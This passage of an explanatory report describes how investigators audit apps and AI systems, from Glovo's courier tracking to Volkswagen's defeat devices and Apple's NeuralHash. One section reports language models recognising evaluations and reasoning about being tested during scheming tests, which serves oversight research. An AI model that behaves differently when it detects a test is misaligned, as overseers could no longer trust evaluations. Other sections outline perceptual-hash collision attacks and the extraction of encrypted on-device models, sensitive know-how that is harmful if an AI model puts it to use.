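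The authority also checked Foodinho's statements against the company's records. Foodinho had said that it never deactivated accounts because couriers turned down work, and that "Bad rating" and "Many reassignments" (orders that a courier refuses or gives up) were on its list of possible reasons but not in use in Italy. A file from its systems showed that operators had recorded both as reasons for disconnecting couriers. A courier could therefore lose access to the platform because of a low rating, even though the rating that the researchers had seen in the traffic was a dummy value.

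To prove that people made these decisions, Foodinho submitted an expert report on its deactivations. The authority read the experts' database query and noticed that it selected only records containing an operator's email address. The sample therefore could not have included any account the system had deactivated on its own, an omission nobody could have spotted from outside the company.

### The order and the fine

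On 13 November 2024, the authority fined Foodinho 5 million euros. It banned the company from using facial recognition on couriers, ordered it to delete the biometric data it held, and required it to give couriers a way to contest automated decisions. Other orders addressed what the researchers had found in the traffic. Foodinho had to turn off location tracking when the app was in the background, show an icon whenever GPS was active, and identify exactly what data it exchanged with other companies through SDKs and APIs.

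EDRi credits Reversing.works with a crucial role in uncovering the off-shift tracking and the sharing of data with other companies. The decision supports this, since the inspection that confirmed both followed the outside report. But much of the rest of the decision, including the facial recognition and the findings on deactivation, rested on evidence from earlier inspections. The authority set a single sum for all the violations, so there is no way to tell how much of the 5 million euros is due to the traffic analysis. Foodinho said it had not known about the fixed rating or some of the transfers to other companies, and the authority treated this ignorance as serious negligence.

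The authority also held an earlier decision against Foodinho. It had fined Foodinho 2.6 million euros in 2021 over its handling of couriers' data, and found that the company had made no significant changes since. According to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre, Foodinho did not contest the 2024 measures but asked for more time to carry them out. The authority extended the deadline for deleting biometric data from 30 to 120 days, and the deadline for the other changes from 60 to 150 days. Glovo now names both Braze and mParticle in its privacy notice for couriers. The version it gave the authority in February 2024 mentioned only general categories of service providers.

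Eurofound (2024), an EU agency for research on working conditions, puts the number of couriers affected at over 35,000. The researchers needed only a test account to find the off-shift tracking, because every courier's phone ran the same app, but counting the people affected required the company's own figures.

### Contact-tracing apps and school software

During the Covid-19 pandemic, many governments introduced apps to warn people who had been near an infected person. In June 2020, Amnesty International published an examination of eleven such apps from Europe, the Middle East and North Africa, and called those of Bahrain, Kuwait and Norway the most invasive. All three frequently uploaded users' GPS coordinates to a central server, so the authorities could follow people's movements live or nearly live. Other countries used apps that exchanged codes between phones over Bluetooth and kept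 most of the information on the device.

Norway suspended its app, Smittestopp, the day before Amnesty published its findings. Amnesty had sent them to the Norwegian authorities about two weeks earlier. Norway's data protection authority had already announced that it intended to ban the app temporarily, arguing that with so few infections in the country, the app was not useful enough to justify its intrusion on privacy. Amnesty's work may have added to the pressure, but the regulator had its own reasons and the power to stop the app.

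The uploads were evidence of what each government could know about its citizens' movements, but not of which officials looked at the data, how long anyone kept it, or whether the police had access. These gaps matter when comparing the three countries, because similar uploads could reach a health institute supervised by an independent regulator or a state where no such regulator could check how the data was used.

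In *"How Dare They Peep into My Private Life?"* (2022), Human Rights Watch applied related methods on a much larger scale, to more than 160 educational apps and websites that 49 governments had recommended for online learning during the pandemic. Its researchers checked the apps' code for trackers and permissions, and examined what data the products sent to other companies. For websites, they used Blacklight, a tool from the news organisation The Markup that visits a page and records its trackers. They concluded that 89% of the products used data in ways that put children's rights at risk or infringed them.

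The 89% figure includes both products that monitored children and products that had the capacity to do so, which an analyst can establish by finding a tracker in the code. A tracker in an app may never run, as the Xinjiang case showed, so 89% is not the share of products that the researchers observed sending children's data. The study's strongest evidence is its recordings of products sending children's data to advertising companies.

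Some education companies answered that they did not collect children's data, and others said that children were not the intended users of their products. Several advertising companies denied knowing that they received such data and said that their clients were responsible for not sending it. Outsiders cannot easily test these answers. A recording of what an app sends can show that a company sent data it denied sending, but not whether the recipient recognised the data as a child's, used it to target advertisements or deleted it.

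### AI assistants in the browser

An AI assistant that works as a browser extension may have access to every page its user opens, including email and medical records. In *Big Help or Big Brother?* (2025), Yash Vekaria and colleagues audited popular Chrome extensions of this kind. They chose assistants that integrate with web search and also work on any other page, because these combine a generative model with continuing access to a person's browsing. They included Merlin, which had a million users, and Perplexity's extension, which had half a million.

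The researchers recorded the extensions' traffic while visiting ordinary and sensitive pages. The assistants mostly relied on models running on servers, so a page's text had to leave the computer before a model could summarise it or answer questions about it. But the assistants often sent much more than that. Several sent the full content of the page to their makers' servers, and some included what the user had typed into forms. Some could start without the user asking. The collection continued on pages with health information and on forms that asked for a US social security number.

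Some assistants also sent users' prompts and identifying data to outside trackers such as Google Analytics, which website owners use to measure their audience. This is harder to justify than sending a page to the model, because answering a question about a page requires processing the page but not sharing the question with an analytics service.

Interception could not show what happened next. Merlin and another assistant, Wiseone, both used OpenAI's GPT-4o model, but a proxy on the user's device records only the traffic between that device and the servers it contacts. If one of those servers passes a page on to a model provider, the proxy cannot record that second transfer. The same limit applied in the Glovo case, where Foodinho told the authority that mParticle could pass information about couriers on to Braze. That transfer would not have appeared in traffic from a courier's phone. A model's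 name sometimes appears in an app's traffic, but an investigator cannot tell from the name how much of the user's data the model received or whether anyone stored it.

Vekaria and colleagues partly overcame this limit by testing what the assistants seemed to remember. They browsed the web as an invented person with a particular age, income and set of interests, then questioned the assistants to see whether their answers reflected that profile. Several assistants inferred such characteristics and used them to personalise later answers, even on unrelated pages. An assistant that does this must have kept information from the earlier browsing or received it again with the new question. If an answer is not personalised, the company may still have stored the browsing data without using it for that reply.

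## Software that behaves differently when it is examined

The researchers who studied Glovo's app relied on a test account. This approach fails if the software can tell an investigator from an ordinary user. Sometimes a developer has written code to do this. A language model can also learn to recognise tests during training, without anyone programming it to.

### How a server controls an app's functions

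Each time they start, many apps send a server details such as the phone's language and the app's version. The server replies with settings, called feature flags, that turn functions on or off. Developers use feature flags for ordinary reasons, such as trying a new screen on a few users or withdrawing a faulty function without issuing a new version. The server can also send the address of a web page, which the app opens inside its own window so that it looks like part of the app. The developer can change that page at any time without changing the app installed on the phone.

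Two people with identical copies of an app may see different functions, depending on what the server sends to each phone. Apple and Google check apps before publishing them, but a reviewer sees only what the server sends to the reviewer's phone that day. Tsai (2026), in *Fake Meta Ads Manager in the App Store*, calls one way to exploit this "the Fortnite feature-flag trick". In 2020, Fortnite's maker, Epic Games, turned on its own payment option after Apple had approved the app.

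An analyst can learn less from decompiling an app when a server controls its behavior. If a function is in the app and the server only switches it on with a feature flag, she can find it in the code, which answers the first of the six questions. If the function arrives as a web page, she finds only code that opens whatever address the server supplies. She cannot see the page or the server's rule for deciding who gets it. Feature flags are also so common that finding one is hardly evidence of deception.

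A recent fraud used a remote switch but left traces on the phone. Saleh (2026), in *Fake Apps Bypass Apple App Review, Then Rank First as Apple Ads*, describes 19 apps that appeared in Apple's App Store within twelve days. Apple had approved them as harmless tools, including a ledger for shops. The switch then turned them into imitations of Meta's Ads Manager, which opened Facebook's real login page and took over the user's session. Heer (2026), in a commentary with the same title, quotes Saleh's finding that all three apps Saleh had downloaded contained the names of the cookies in which Facebook stores a login. A shop ledger doesn't need these, so an analyst could have become suspicious without seeing the app turn into an imitation of Ads Manager.

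### The AI Forensics study of hidden deepfake generators

The non-profit AI Forensics mostly audits recommender systems and generative AI. Its November 2026 report, *Advertised by Design*, is about "nudify" apps, which turn photographs of real people into sexual images without their consent. Paul Bouchaud led the research. WIRED published its own investigation of the same network on 2 November.

Bouchaud's team examined a Google Play app that offered to change the hairstyle or clothes in a photograph. They analysed the app's code and its interfaces with outside services, according to *日常AI工具暗藏性深偽功能 研究揭廣告與商店審核漏洞* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report that summarises *Advertised by Design*. People who installed the app from its ordinary store page got everyday editing tools, but those who came through an advert on one of Meta's platforms could get a different web interface, loaded inside the app,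 that generated sexual images.

Another app in the network, Viefur, claimed to make portraits of pets. *More Than 400 Apps and Domains Hid Abusive Deepfake Tools, Investigation Finds* (Patel, 2026) reports that when a user downloaded any of the apps, it sent a server the user's language, a unique identifier and the referral source (how the user reached the app). The server then determined whether the app showed its advertised functions or its hidden ones. The researchers did not establish every condition that affected the result. *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (Gangwar, 2026) reports one apparent trigger, downloading the app straight after clicking an explicit advert. The evidence for two interfaces is therefore stronger than the evidence for how the server selected between them.

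Bouchaud's team identified 444 records of related apps by following links in the configuration data of the websites behind the apps. On 11 September 2026, 27 of the apps were still on Google Play and 21 were in Apple's App Store. Most of the 444 were in neither store on that date, so Gangwar's description of more than 400 apps and websites "freely available" across the two stores is misleading. The team also searched Meta's advert database for wording and other features typical of the network, and counted more than 84,000 matching adverts since January 2026. That total depends on how well those features separate the network's adverts from others.

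The 27 apps on Google Play together had more than 350,000 downloads, and many were rated for all ages. Some users may have seen only pet portraits or hairstyles, so fewer people may have had access to the generator than the download count suggests. At least one user saw through the disguise and complained in a public review that DiffAI, which had over 100,000 downloads, contained templates for making child sexual abuse material.

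Bouchaud described the network as a single commercial operation that used hundreds of disposable apps and websites. Shared configuration data is good evidence of a connection, although separate businesses that buy from the same software supplier can share it too. Investigators also traced the apps to Chinese developers and a Hong Kong company, KeLing Technology Limited, which reportedly removed signs of the connection after journalists contacted it.

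Google had removed most of the apps before WIRED contacted it, and did not comment. Apple removed 19, including Viefur, after receiving details of the investigation. Meta said it had acted against 11,600 advertising accounts and more than 4,700 business pages, and had blocked 209 apps from advertising. WIRED found that similar apps and adverts were still appearing as it finished its investigation.

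Apple said the apps had complied with its rules when it reviewed them, and that the developers had later replaced the content of the website each app loaded. The researchers found a server that showed different content to different users, though both could be true of the same app. If the developers had only replaced the content, Apple could catch them by reviewing the app again a week later. But if the server shows harmless tools to everyone who arrives from the ordinary store page, a second review by that route would also miss the generator.

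Apple had already tightened the wording of its rules on 16 October (Mendes, 2026, *Apple’s new App Store rules crack down on AI nudification*). Rechsteiner (2026) explains in *Apple verschärft App-Store-Regeln gegen Nudify-Apps und KI-Deepfakes* that rule 2.5.19 covers apps that claim one purpose during review and unlock another after approval. Developers of such apps can lose their accounts. Heer points out that the ban on hidden features is not new, and that each of the fake Ads Manager apps came from a different developer account, which weakens the threat of losing an account.

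Saleh's experience supports this doubt. He reported the same fraud to Apple in July 2025, with samples of the apps and recordings of their traffic. Apple removed those apps one at a time and closed his report as out of scope. In December 2026, it removed the 19 new apps a day after he published. Removing an app from a store also doesn't disable copies that people already have. Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify* (2026) found that nudify apps still worked on its test phones after Apple and Google had taken them down.

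### Volkswagen's emissions software

The best-known software of this kind was in Volkswagen's diesel cars. Regulators measure a car's emissions on a chassis dynamometer, a fixture that holds the car in place while its wheels turn. The driver follows a fixed, public speed profile, so anyone can calculate how far the car should have travelled at each moment. One American test lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 11.04 miles. A car on a real street would match this profile only by chance.

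Volkswagen's engine software used time and distance, among other things, to recognise an emissions test. When it detected ordinary driving, it turned off some emission controls, and some cars then emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. This helped the company because, according to a complaint by New York's attorney general, the car's soot filter would otherwise have lasted only 50,000 miles in normal use, when the standard required 120,000. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of using a "defeat device", the legal term for something that makes emission controls less effective in normal driving.

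Few technical details were public until 2017, when Contag, Li and colleagues published *How They Did It*, an analysis of the software, or firmware, stored in the car's engine control unit. Bosch made the unit, and the researchers obtained its technical documents from websites for enthusiasts who retune their engines. These documents name the variables in the code and describe what each part does. The researchers first worked out by hand how the software detected a test, then built CurveDiff, a static analysis program that finds the same logic in other versions of the firmware. They ran it on 926 firmware images and found a potential defeat device in 406 of them, spanning eight years and more than a dozen car models.

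*How they did it* (2017), a blog extract of the results, reports that 333 firmware images had at least one active profile, meaning a set of test conditions for the software to look for. The other 73 contained the logic but had no active profile. The extract also describes a refinement in firmware that Volkswagen released for Passat cars in December 2014. It took the angle of the steering wheel into account, since a driver on a dynamometer has no reason to steer.

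The firmware also helped show who was responsible. Contag and colleagues found strong evidence that Bosch had created the code, and none that carmakers had written any of the software in the unit. According to an announcement by UC San Diego, where three of the researchers worked, carmakers enabled the code by entering particular parameters. The conclusion about responsibility relies partly on documents the researchers obtained from sources other than Bosch. They could not be certain that the documents were authentic, but all carried Bosch's copyright notice and showed no sign of alteration.

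Contag and colleagues found a simpler device, based on a timer, in the Fiat 500X. European authorities were already investigating Fiat Chrysler because road tests had shown much higher emissions than the official tests. The timer in the firmware could explain the discrepancy. Neither the Volkswagen device nor the Fiat one depended on a remote server, so researchers could study the complete switch. Bouchaud's team could not do this with the nudify apps, because a server determined which behavior the apps showed.

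Outsiders who cannot read an engine's firmware can still compare its behaviour under different conditions. *Catching defeat devices* (Bernard, German and colleagues, 2019), written for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, proposes a seven-step method that uses vehicle tests to look for suspicious changes in emission control. A survey by D'Argenio and Köhl covers mathematical methods for investigators with or without access to the software. For those with access, the methods include model checking, which systematically explores the states a program can reach.

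### Language models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a language model's ability to tell a test from real use. An early sign came in 2024, when Anthropic asked its model Claude 3 Opus to find a sentence in a long text. The response included a remark that someone might have inserted the sentence as a joke or to check whether the model was paying attention.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured this ability in twelve models. They collected 746 transcripts, of which 413 came from tests and 333 from ordinary use, and showed them to each model. After each transcript, they asked up to five questions about whether it came from a test. If vₖ is 1 when the model's answer to question k indicates a test and 0 when it indicates ordinary use, the transcript's score over K questions is

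P(eval) = (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_K) / K.

The researchers then calculated each model's AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen transcript of ordinary use, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Newer models did better than older ones from the same company, with OpenAI's, for example, rising from 0.78 to 0.83.

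In 2025, Needham and colleagues reported values of up to 0.83 across nine models, and 0.95 for transcripts in which a model carried out tasks as an agent. They used different transcripts and questions, so the gap between 0.83 and 0.89 does not measure a year's progress.

These studies may partly measure sensitivity to writing style. Li and colleagues had six models judge transcripts of ordinary use that the same models had produced. All six found the transcripts from one Claude model the least like a test. Which model wrote a transcript accounted for 11.25% of the variation in scores, when it should have accounted for none. The researchers could only partly correct for this in their main results because they had few transcripts of some kinds.

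A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, or act on it. Li and colleagues treat this propensity as a separate question and did not measure it. Other evidence comes from the reasoning that models write out before they answer. In 2025, Apollo Research found Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoning about being in a test in up to a third of runs designed to test whether it would scheme. According to *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), the model often understood exactly what such tests were for. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being in a test in 20% of cases early in training and 80% later. These figures are lower bounds on how often the models recognised tests, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

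A model may behave better than usual because it detects a test, or worse because it concludes that nothing in a simulation has real consequences. When several groups altered the internal signals associated with this awareness, the models' safety-related behaviour changed, which is evidence that the awareness affects behaviour.

Such experiments require the weights. In 2025, Nguyen and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights anyone can download, to detect whether its input was a test, and they succeeded. An outside investigator cannot repeat this on a model that stays on a company's servers. Even with the weights, she would find nothing as readable as the logic in Volkswagen's firmware. That logic was also evidence that somebody had decided to make the software behave differently during tests, whereas a model can come to do so without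 its developer intending it.

A company could also pair a language model with a hand-coded switch. For instance, its server software might send requests from suspected auditors to a more cautious model. An investigator who saw only the answers could not tell whether the difference came from such a rule or from behavior the model had learned.

### Comparing ordinary use with test conditions

For apps, the best approach is to reach the product as its real users do. An investigator can install the same version through the store's search page and through an advert, keeping the phone model, language and date the same. If the two copies show different functions, the install route probably caused the difference, and repeating the comparison makes chance a less likely explanation. The investigator can vary the account, country and time in the same way. The Tech Transparency Project used test accounts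 for a 13-year-old boy, with and without parental controls, and could download dozens of nudify apps either way.

She also needs new phones or fresh accounts, because a server that receives a unique identifier may link her to an earlier visit. Since the server can change its reply at any time, she should record the screen and the traffic together and keep the file she installed. Saleh's 2025 report to Apple included recordings, network captures and hashes of the apps, so anyone with the same files could confirm what he had tested.

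This work can show whether a function runs, the second of the six questions, even if the function was never in the app's own code. It is much less useful for the sixth, whether an investigator can rule out a hidden behaviour. Five routes to an app, six languages, ten countries and four kinds of account already make 1,200 combinations, and the server's response may depend on something else. Public reviews and adverts can help investigators choose which combinations to try first, as the complaint about DiffAI would have done.

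With a language model, the comparison affects the fifth question, how the model tends to behave, because results from tests the model recognises may not apply to ordinary use. An outsider with black-box access can use Li and colleagues' method to check how recognisable her test is before relying on it. She can also make the test more realistic by taking a real conversation, removing the model's last reply and having the model under study write a new one.

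Li and colleagues tried this with up to nine messages replaced, and traces of the original model's style still affected the scores. They recommend starting from conversations with models of the same family instead. Users could donate these. An investigator would still have to match the topics to those in her test, because donors may ask about different things.

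## Models and records taken from devices

A researcher who tests a model on a company's server cannot be sure that the server handles her requests like everyone else's. If the model runs on her own phone or laptop, she can copy it and test the copy offline. This lets her answer the fifth of the six questions, how the model tends to behave, much more fully than she could through a website. Devices also keep records of what a system did on a particular occasion, which can help answer the second question, whether a function ran.

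### What a copy makes possible

*SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security research on mobile AI, compares apps that send requests to a model on a server, like the lender's app, with apps that run the model on the phone. For the second kind, the developer has to put the model's structure and weights on the phone, often as a file in a standard format such as .tflite or .mlmodel, and anyone who controls the phone can look for that file.

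An investigator with a working copy of a model can query it as often as her computer allows, without an account or a fee. She can keep the same version for years and repeat a test exactly, provided the model does not use random numbers. She can also read the weights and use them to calculate the gradient, which is how much a small change to each part of the input would alter the output. The gradient lets her search for inputs that cause errors instead of guessing at them.

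For *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) gathered 1,137 files and fragments of the models that Apple builds into its operating systems, taking them from system images and two devices. They could read learned weights in 368 of these. Many of Apple's compiled models do not load in ordinary desktop tools, so the researchers wrote a converter, which made 155 more of them usable.

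One model, which sorts text messages in Indian English into promotional and transactional ones, labelled all 20 of the researchers' test messages correctly. When they inserted zero-width characters, which a reader cannot see, the label changed on 13 messages. Copies of the model from an iPhone image, an iPad image and a test device gave bit-identical outputs. Twenty messages are too few for a precise error rate, but anyone with the same file and messages can check the result.

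A model file may not be enough to reproduce a feature. The American version of the filter takes numbers as input, and the researchers never found the component that turns text into those numbers. They substituted one that assigned pseudo-random numbers to each character, and 14 of 20 labels changed. They call this result an approximate upper bound for the real filter, but it is weak evidence even for that, because Apple never trained the network on such numbers.

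The researchers also wrote ten phishing messages, and the filters labelled eight or nine of them transactional. They did not test which folder a phone would put them in. They reported three other problems to Apple, including a model that crashed when it loaded. Apple reproduced the crash but declined all three reports because none of the problems crossed a security boundary.

### What encryption and secure hardware take away

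Some developers encrypt the model file. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Mind Your Weight(s)*, looked for encrypted models by measuring how random a file's bytes are. If pᵢ is the share of bytes with the value i, the file's entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

summed over the 256 possible values. The maximum is 8, which a file reaches when every value is equally common. Unencrypted models typically scored between 3.5 and 7.5, while encrypted ones came very close to 8, so the researchers set their threshold at 7.99. Compressed files also score high, and they excluded these by file type.

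Encryption of this kind protects a model only until the app uses it, because the app first has to decrypt the weights into the phone's memory. Sun and colleagues used Frida, a tool for inserting code into a running app, to copy each large block of memory just before the app released it. By then the model was complete and decrypted. They kept the method simple to find out what a competent but not exceptional attacker could do.

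Secure hardware blocks this way of extracting models. Arm's TrustZone, for example, divides a phone's processor into an ordinary part and a protected part, whose memory should be unreadable even to someone with full control of the ordinary system. *TZ-LLM* (2025) proposes running whole language models in the protected part, because encrypting the model file alone doesn't stop an attacker from taking the weights from memory. Sun and colleagues had earlier found that 54% of the apps with on-device models in their sample used the phone's graphics processor for speed. Programs in the protected part could not easily use that processor, so developers had a practical reason to leave models outside. According to Huang and colleagues, some designs protect only selected layers or weights and leave the rest in the ordinary part.

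If a developer protects the whole model, an investigator cannot access its weights or gradients or move it to a faster computer. She can still use the app on her own phone and record its answers.

### How many apps ship unprotected models

Sun and colleagues examined 46,753 Android apps from one American and two Chinese app stores. They found on-device models in 1,468 apps, 602 (41%) of which did not encrypt them. On Google Play, 26% of apps with models protected them, compared with 66% on the Chinese store 360 Mobile Assistant.

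The researchers reported that they could extract models from 66% of the apps that used encryption. They also give a lower figure of 43%, which counts the 347 apps containing the 18 different models they recovered. A few models could account for so many apps because companies such as SenseTime sell the same face-recognition software to many developers.

*THEMIS* (2025), which describes a tool for adding ownership marks to models already in apps, reports a newer survey of 63,121 apps from Google Play. Of these, 403 contained models in Google's TFLite format. They held 1,345 unencrypted models and 21 encrypted ones. The tool extracted 19 of the encrypted models, while the method of Sun and colleagues extracted seven.

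At most 21 of the 403 apps had only encrypted models, so between 382 and 403 shipped at least one unprotected model. That is about 0.6% of the apps collected, compared with 1.3% in the older sample. The two studies used different methods, so the lower share does not show that developers have become more careful. Sun and colleagues chose new, trending and recently updated apps and searched for many model formats, whereas the newer study covered one format and app categories related to computer vision. The newer study also identified models partly by their file names, so it could have missed encrypted models with unusual names.

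Judging from the two samples, roughly one Android app in 100 ships an unprotected model. This estimate is probably too low for today's apps. Sun and colleagues found another 109 apps that contained machine-learning software but no model, and so presumably downloaded one after installation. Google has since released versions of its Gemma 4 language model small enough for phones. The estimate also leaves out models built into the operating system, like Apple's message filters, which come with every phone.

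Copying a model file from an app is easier than getting the model to run. *NeuroDeX* (2025) reports that DeMistify, an automated tool that extracts both the model and the surrounding code it needs from an app, ran 82.73% of models.

### Apple's NeuralHash

In August 2021, Apple announced a plan to check photographs for known child sexual abuse material before they reached its iCloud storage service. The phone would compute a hash of each photograph with a function called NeuralHash and compare it with an encrypted list. Unlike the MD5 hashes in the Xinjiang border app, NeuralHash is a perceptual hash, designed to give the same result for a photograph and a resized or cropped copy.

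*Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2021) describes how Apple's NeuralHash computes the hash of an image. The phone shrinks the image to 360 by 360 pixels, and a neural network with 1.8 million weights turns it into 128 numbers. The phone then multiplies these by a fixed matrix to get 96 numbers. Each bit of the hash is 1 if the corresponding number is positive and 0 otherwise.

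A Reddit user called AsuharietYgvar found the function in iOS 14.3 that same month. According to AppleInsider's *Outdated Apple CSAM detection algorithm harvested from iOS 14.3*, it was hidden among the system's APIs under the name MobileNetV3. The user rebuilt it in Python and published the code with instructions for extracting the files. OSnews reports that another user, Cory Cornelius, soon produced a collision, two different images with the same hash.

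Struppek and colleagues extracted the network and the matrix from a Mac and tested how easily they could force collisions. They had no access to the real list, so they made a substitute from 20,580 photographs of dogs. For each of 10,000 other images, they took the closest hash on this list as the target. They wrote the target as 96 values tᵢ, each +1 or −1, and measured the remaining mismatch as

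L = (1/96) Σ max(0, −yᵢtᵢ).

Each term is zero once yᵢ has the right sign. The gradient shows how to change every pixel so that L falls. The researchers also added a penalty for visible changes to the picture. They forced a collision for 90.81% of the images, after an average of 1,190 small steps. Many of the altered images had patches of odd colour, though these were often hardly noticeable.

Apple responded that people were analysing a "generic version" and not the final one for iCloud. Vice also quotes Apple's documentation, which said that NeuralHash was part of the signed operating system, where security researchers could "verify that it behaves as described". These statements are hard to reconcile, because if the operating system contained only a generic version, researchers could not verify the function Apple intended to use. The blog Educated Guesswork pointed out that concealing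 the final version would undercut Apple's promise of verifiability.

Apple did not explain what would make the final version harder to fool. It would still have been a neural network on users' devices, and anyone who extracted its weights could have calculated gradients in the same way. Changing the network would have made the published collisions useless but would not necessarily have prevented new ones.

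Apple had a better answer to the fear that someone could frame an innocent person. MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version* (2021) reports that once an account passed a threshold of about 30 images, a second, private algorithm on Apple's servers would check the matches, and people would then review them. An attacker would also have needed hashes from the secret list. Roboflow, a computer vision company, ran colliding images through OpenAI's CLIP, a different image model, and CLIP told them apart. This makes Apple's second check plausible, but the algorithm on Apple's servers was not CLIP, and no outsider could test it.

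The second check would not have prevented evasion. Struppek and colleagues also altered images so that their hashes no longer matched, in some cases with ordinary edits. A photograph that produced no match on the phone would not have counted towards the threshold, so the server would not have examined it.

Apple withdrew the plan after criticism of its privacy and security, so outsiders never got a final version to compare. The extraction contributed to the security criticism, but many objections would have applied even to a perfectly accurate scanner. *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that NeuralHash is still on all Apple devices and that Apple has not disclosed its current purpose. The presence of NeuralHash does not show that Apple scans anyone's photographs. The paper also reports several collisions between different-looking images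 of human faces. Finding a collision in a 96-bit hash by brute force should in theory take 2⁴⁸ attempts, or about 281 trillion.

### Proctorio's face detector

Proctorio is software that monitors students through their webcams while they take exams at home. Many students of colour had reported that such programs could not detect their faces. In 2021, a student named Akash Satheesan examined the copy that Proctorio installs on a student's computer.

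Satheesan found that the files Proctorio uses for face detection were identical to ones published by OpenCV, a free library of computer vision software. Slashdot's *Proctorio Is Using Racist Algorithms To Detect Faces*, which reproduces part of a Motherboard report, adds that Proctorio's detector and the OpenCV models gave identical results on the same set of faces. A security researcher whom Motherboard consulted repeated the analysis and confirmed it.

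Because of this match, Satheesan could run a much larger test, using the public models on any collection of photographs without taking an exam or sending anything to Proctorio. The test used nearly 11,000 faces from FairFace, a dataset labelled by race and ethnicity. The models failed to detect a face in 57% of the images labelled as including Black faces. They did better with other groups but were still far from perfect. In one comparison, they detected a white face but missed a Black face in nearly the same position. The labels record race, so the test did not measure skin colour directly.

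Proctorio responds in *Setting the Record Straight* that outside firms have audited its AI since 2019 and that its auditors have "found no measurable bias" in its face detection. It makes the audit reports available to current and prospective partners. This finding and the FairFace result could both be accurate if the auditors used different images, such as webcam recordings of people facing the screen. The FairFace photographs were not taken for exams, and missing a face in a single photograph is different from losing a student's face throughout a two-hour test.

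The 57% figure is therefore the component's failure rate on one dataset, not the proportion of Black students whose faces Proctorio failed to detect. To estimate that proportion, Satheesan would have needed recordings of real exams and Proctorio's rules for how long a face must be missing before it matters. The disparity is still a serious concern because, according to the AI Incident Database, Proctorio flags students to their instructors if it does not detect their faces. A student could therefore come under suspicion because of a failure in a free component that anyone can download and test.

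### The missing record of a Tesla crash

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, investigators needed a record of what a system had done in one accident. On 25 April 2019, a Tesla Model S drove through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 miles per hour. The car killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The driver, George McGee, said he was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, and had looked away to pick up a dropped phone.

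Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that a Tesla recorded a "collision snapshot" of what its cameras detected and uploaded it automatically after the crash. Tesla's system sent a confirmation, and the car then marked its own copy for deletion. A Tesla engineer later testified that someone at the company had probably deleted the server's copy as well. When a police investigator took the car's computers to a Tesla service centre two months after the crash, a technician told him the data was corrupted. For years, Tesla told the victims' lawyers that it did not have the snapshot.

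In 2024, the lawyers recovered the computers from the Florida Highway Patrol. They hired a hacker known online as greentheonly, who had spent years retrieving data from damaged Teslas. Tesla suggested turning on the Autopilot computer to see what it held. The hacker objected because starting it could trigger a software update that overwrote the evidence. Electrek (2025) reports that the court allowed engineers to make a bit-for-bit copy of the flash memory instead. Such a copy can include deleted files, because a computer usually leaves their contents in place until it needs the space.

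The hacker found the data in the copy within minutes, along with confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot. Outsiders can rarely tell from a device whether particular data reached the company's server, as the hacker could here. But the car contained no record of what happened to the data on the server, and the lawyers learned about the probable deletion only from the engineer's testimony.

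The jury saw an annotated video that the hacker made from the data. It showed the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and, in a later frame, a pedestrian at about 116 feet. It also showed the car planning a path through Angulo's parked truck, where the couple were standing. At 62 miles per hour, a car covers 170 feet in about 1.9 seconds and 116 feet in about 1.3.

Both sides relied on the video. The victims' lead lawyer argued that the car had failed to warn McGee that the road was ending. Tesla's lawyer said the video showed that McGee would have had plenty of time to react if he had been watching the road. The distances do not settle this, because they show when the car's software recognised the obstacles, and an attentive driver might have seen the end of the road earlier. The jurors also had to consider whether the design was defective. Marquette University Law School's *Jury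 Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) identifies two main arguments that it was: Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on unsuitable roads, and its system for keeping them attentive was inadequate.

In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and ordered it to pay $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. A person familiar with Tesla's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute over the data probably had a significant effect on the decision, while Tesla called it irrelevant in its request for a new trial. Judge Beth Bloom did not find sufficient evidence that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose, but she made the company reimburse the victims' side for the cost of retrieving it.

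In February 2026, Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, where the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the case as pending. The Chamber, a business lobby, filed a brief supporting Tesla in July. So did the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia, who want the court to throw out the verdict or at least reduce the punitive damages (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*).

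The same method might not work after a new crash. Greentheonly said that Tesla had tightened its controls and that he could no longer extract the data from a similar accident.

### When the device only forwards requests

Many apps rely on a model that runs on a server, so there is no model on the device to copy. Sun and colleagues searched their sample for software that connects to the AI services of Google, Amazon and Baidu, and found it in 1,341 apps, nearly as many as had models on the device. The search would have missed other companies' services, so the real number was probably higher. Of these apps, 182 also had a model on the device. An investigator who extracts that model may have only the part that detects a face or a spoken word, while a server does the rest.

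An investigator testing a remote model can record her requests and the answers, but she cannot keep a copy of the model. The company can replace it without warning, and she cannot then repeat an earlier test on the old version. She may not know which model is answering her. The company can also limit her queries or close her account. Researchers have recovered parts of some models through an API, but in general the weights stay on the server, so she cannot calculate gradients as Struppek and colleagues did. She also cannot compare files, as Satheesan did to identify Proctorio's detector.

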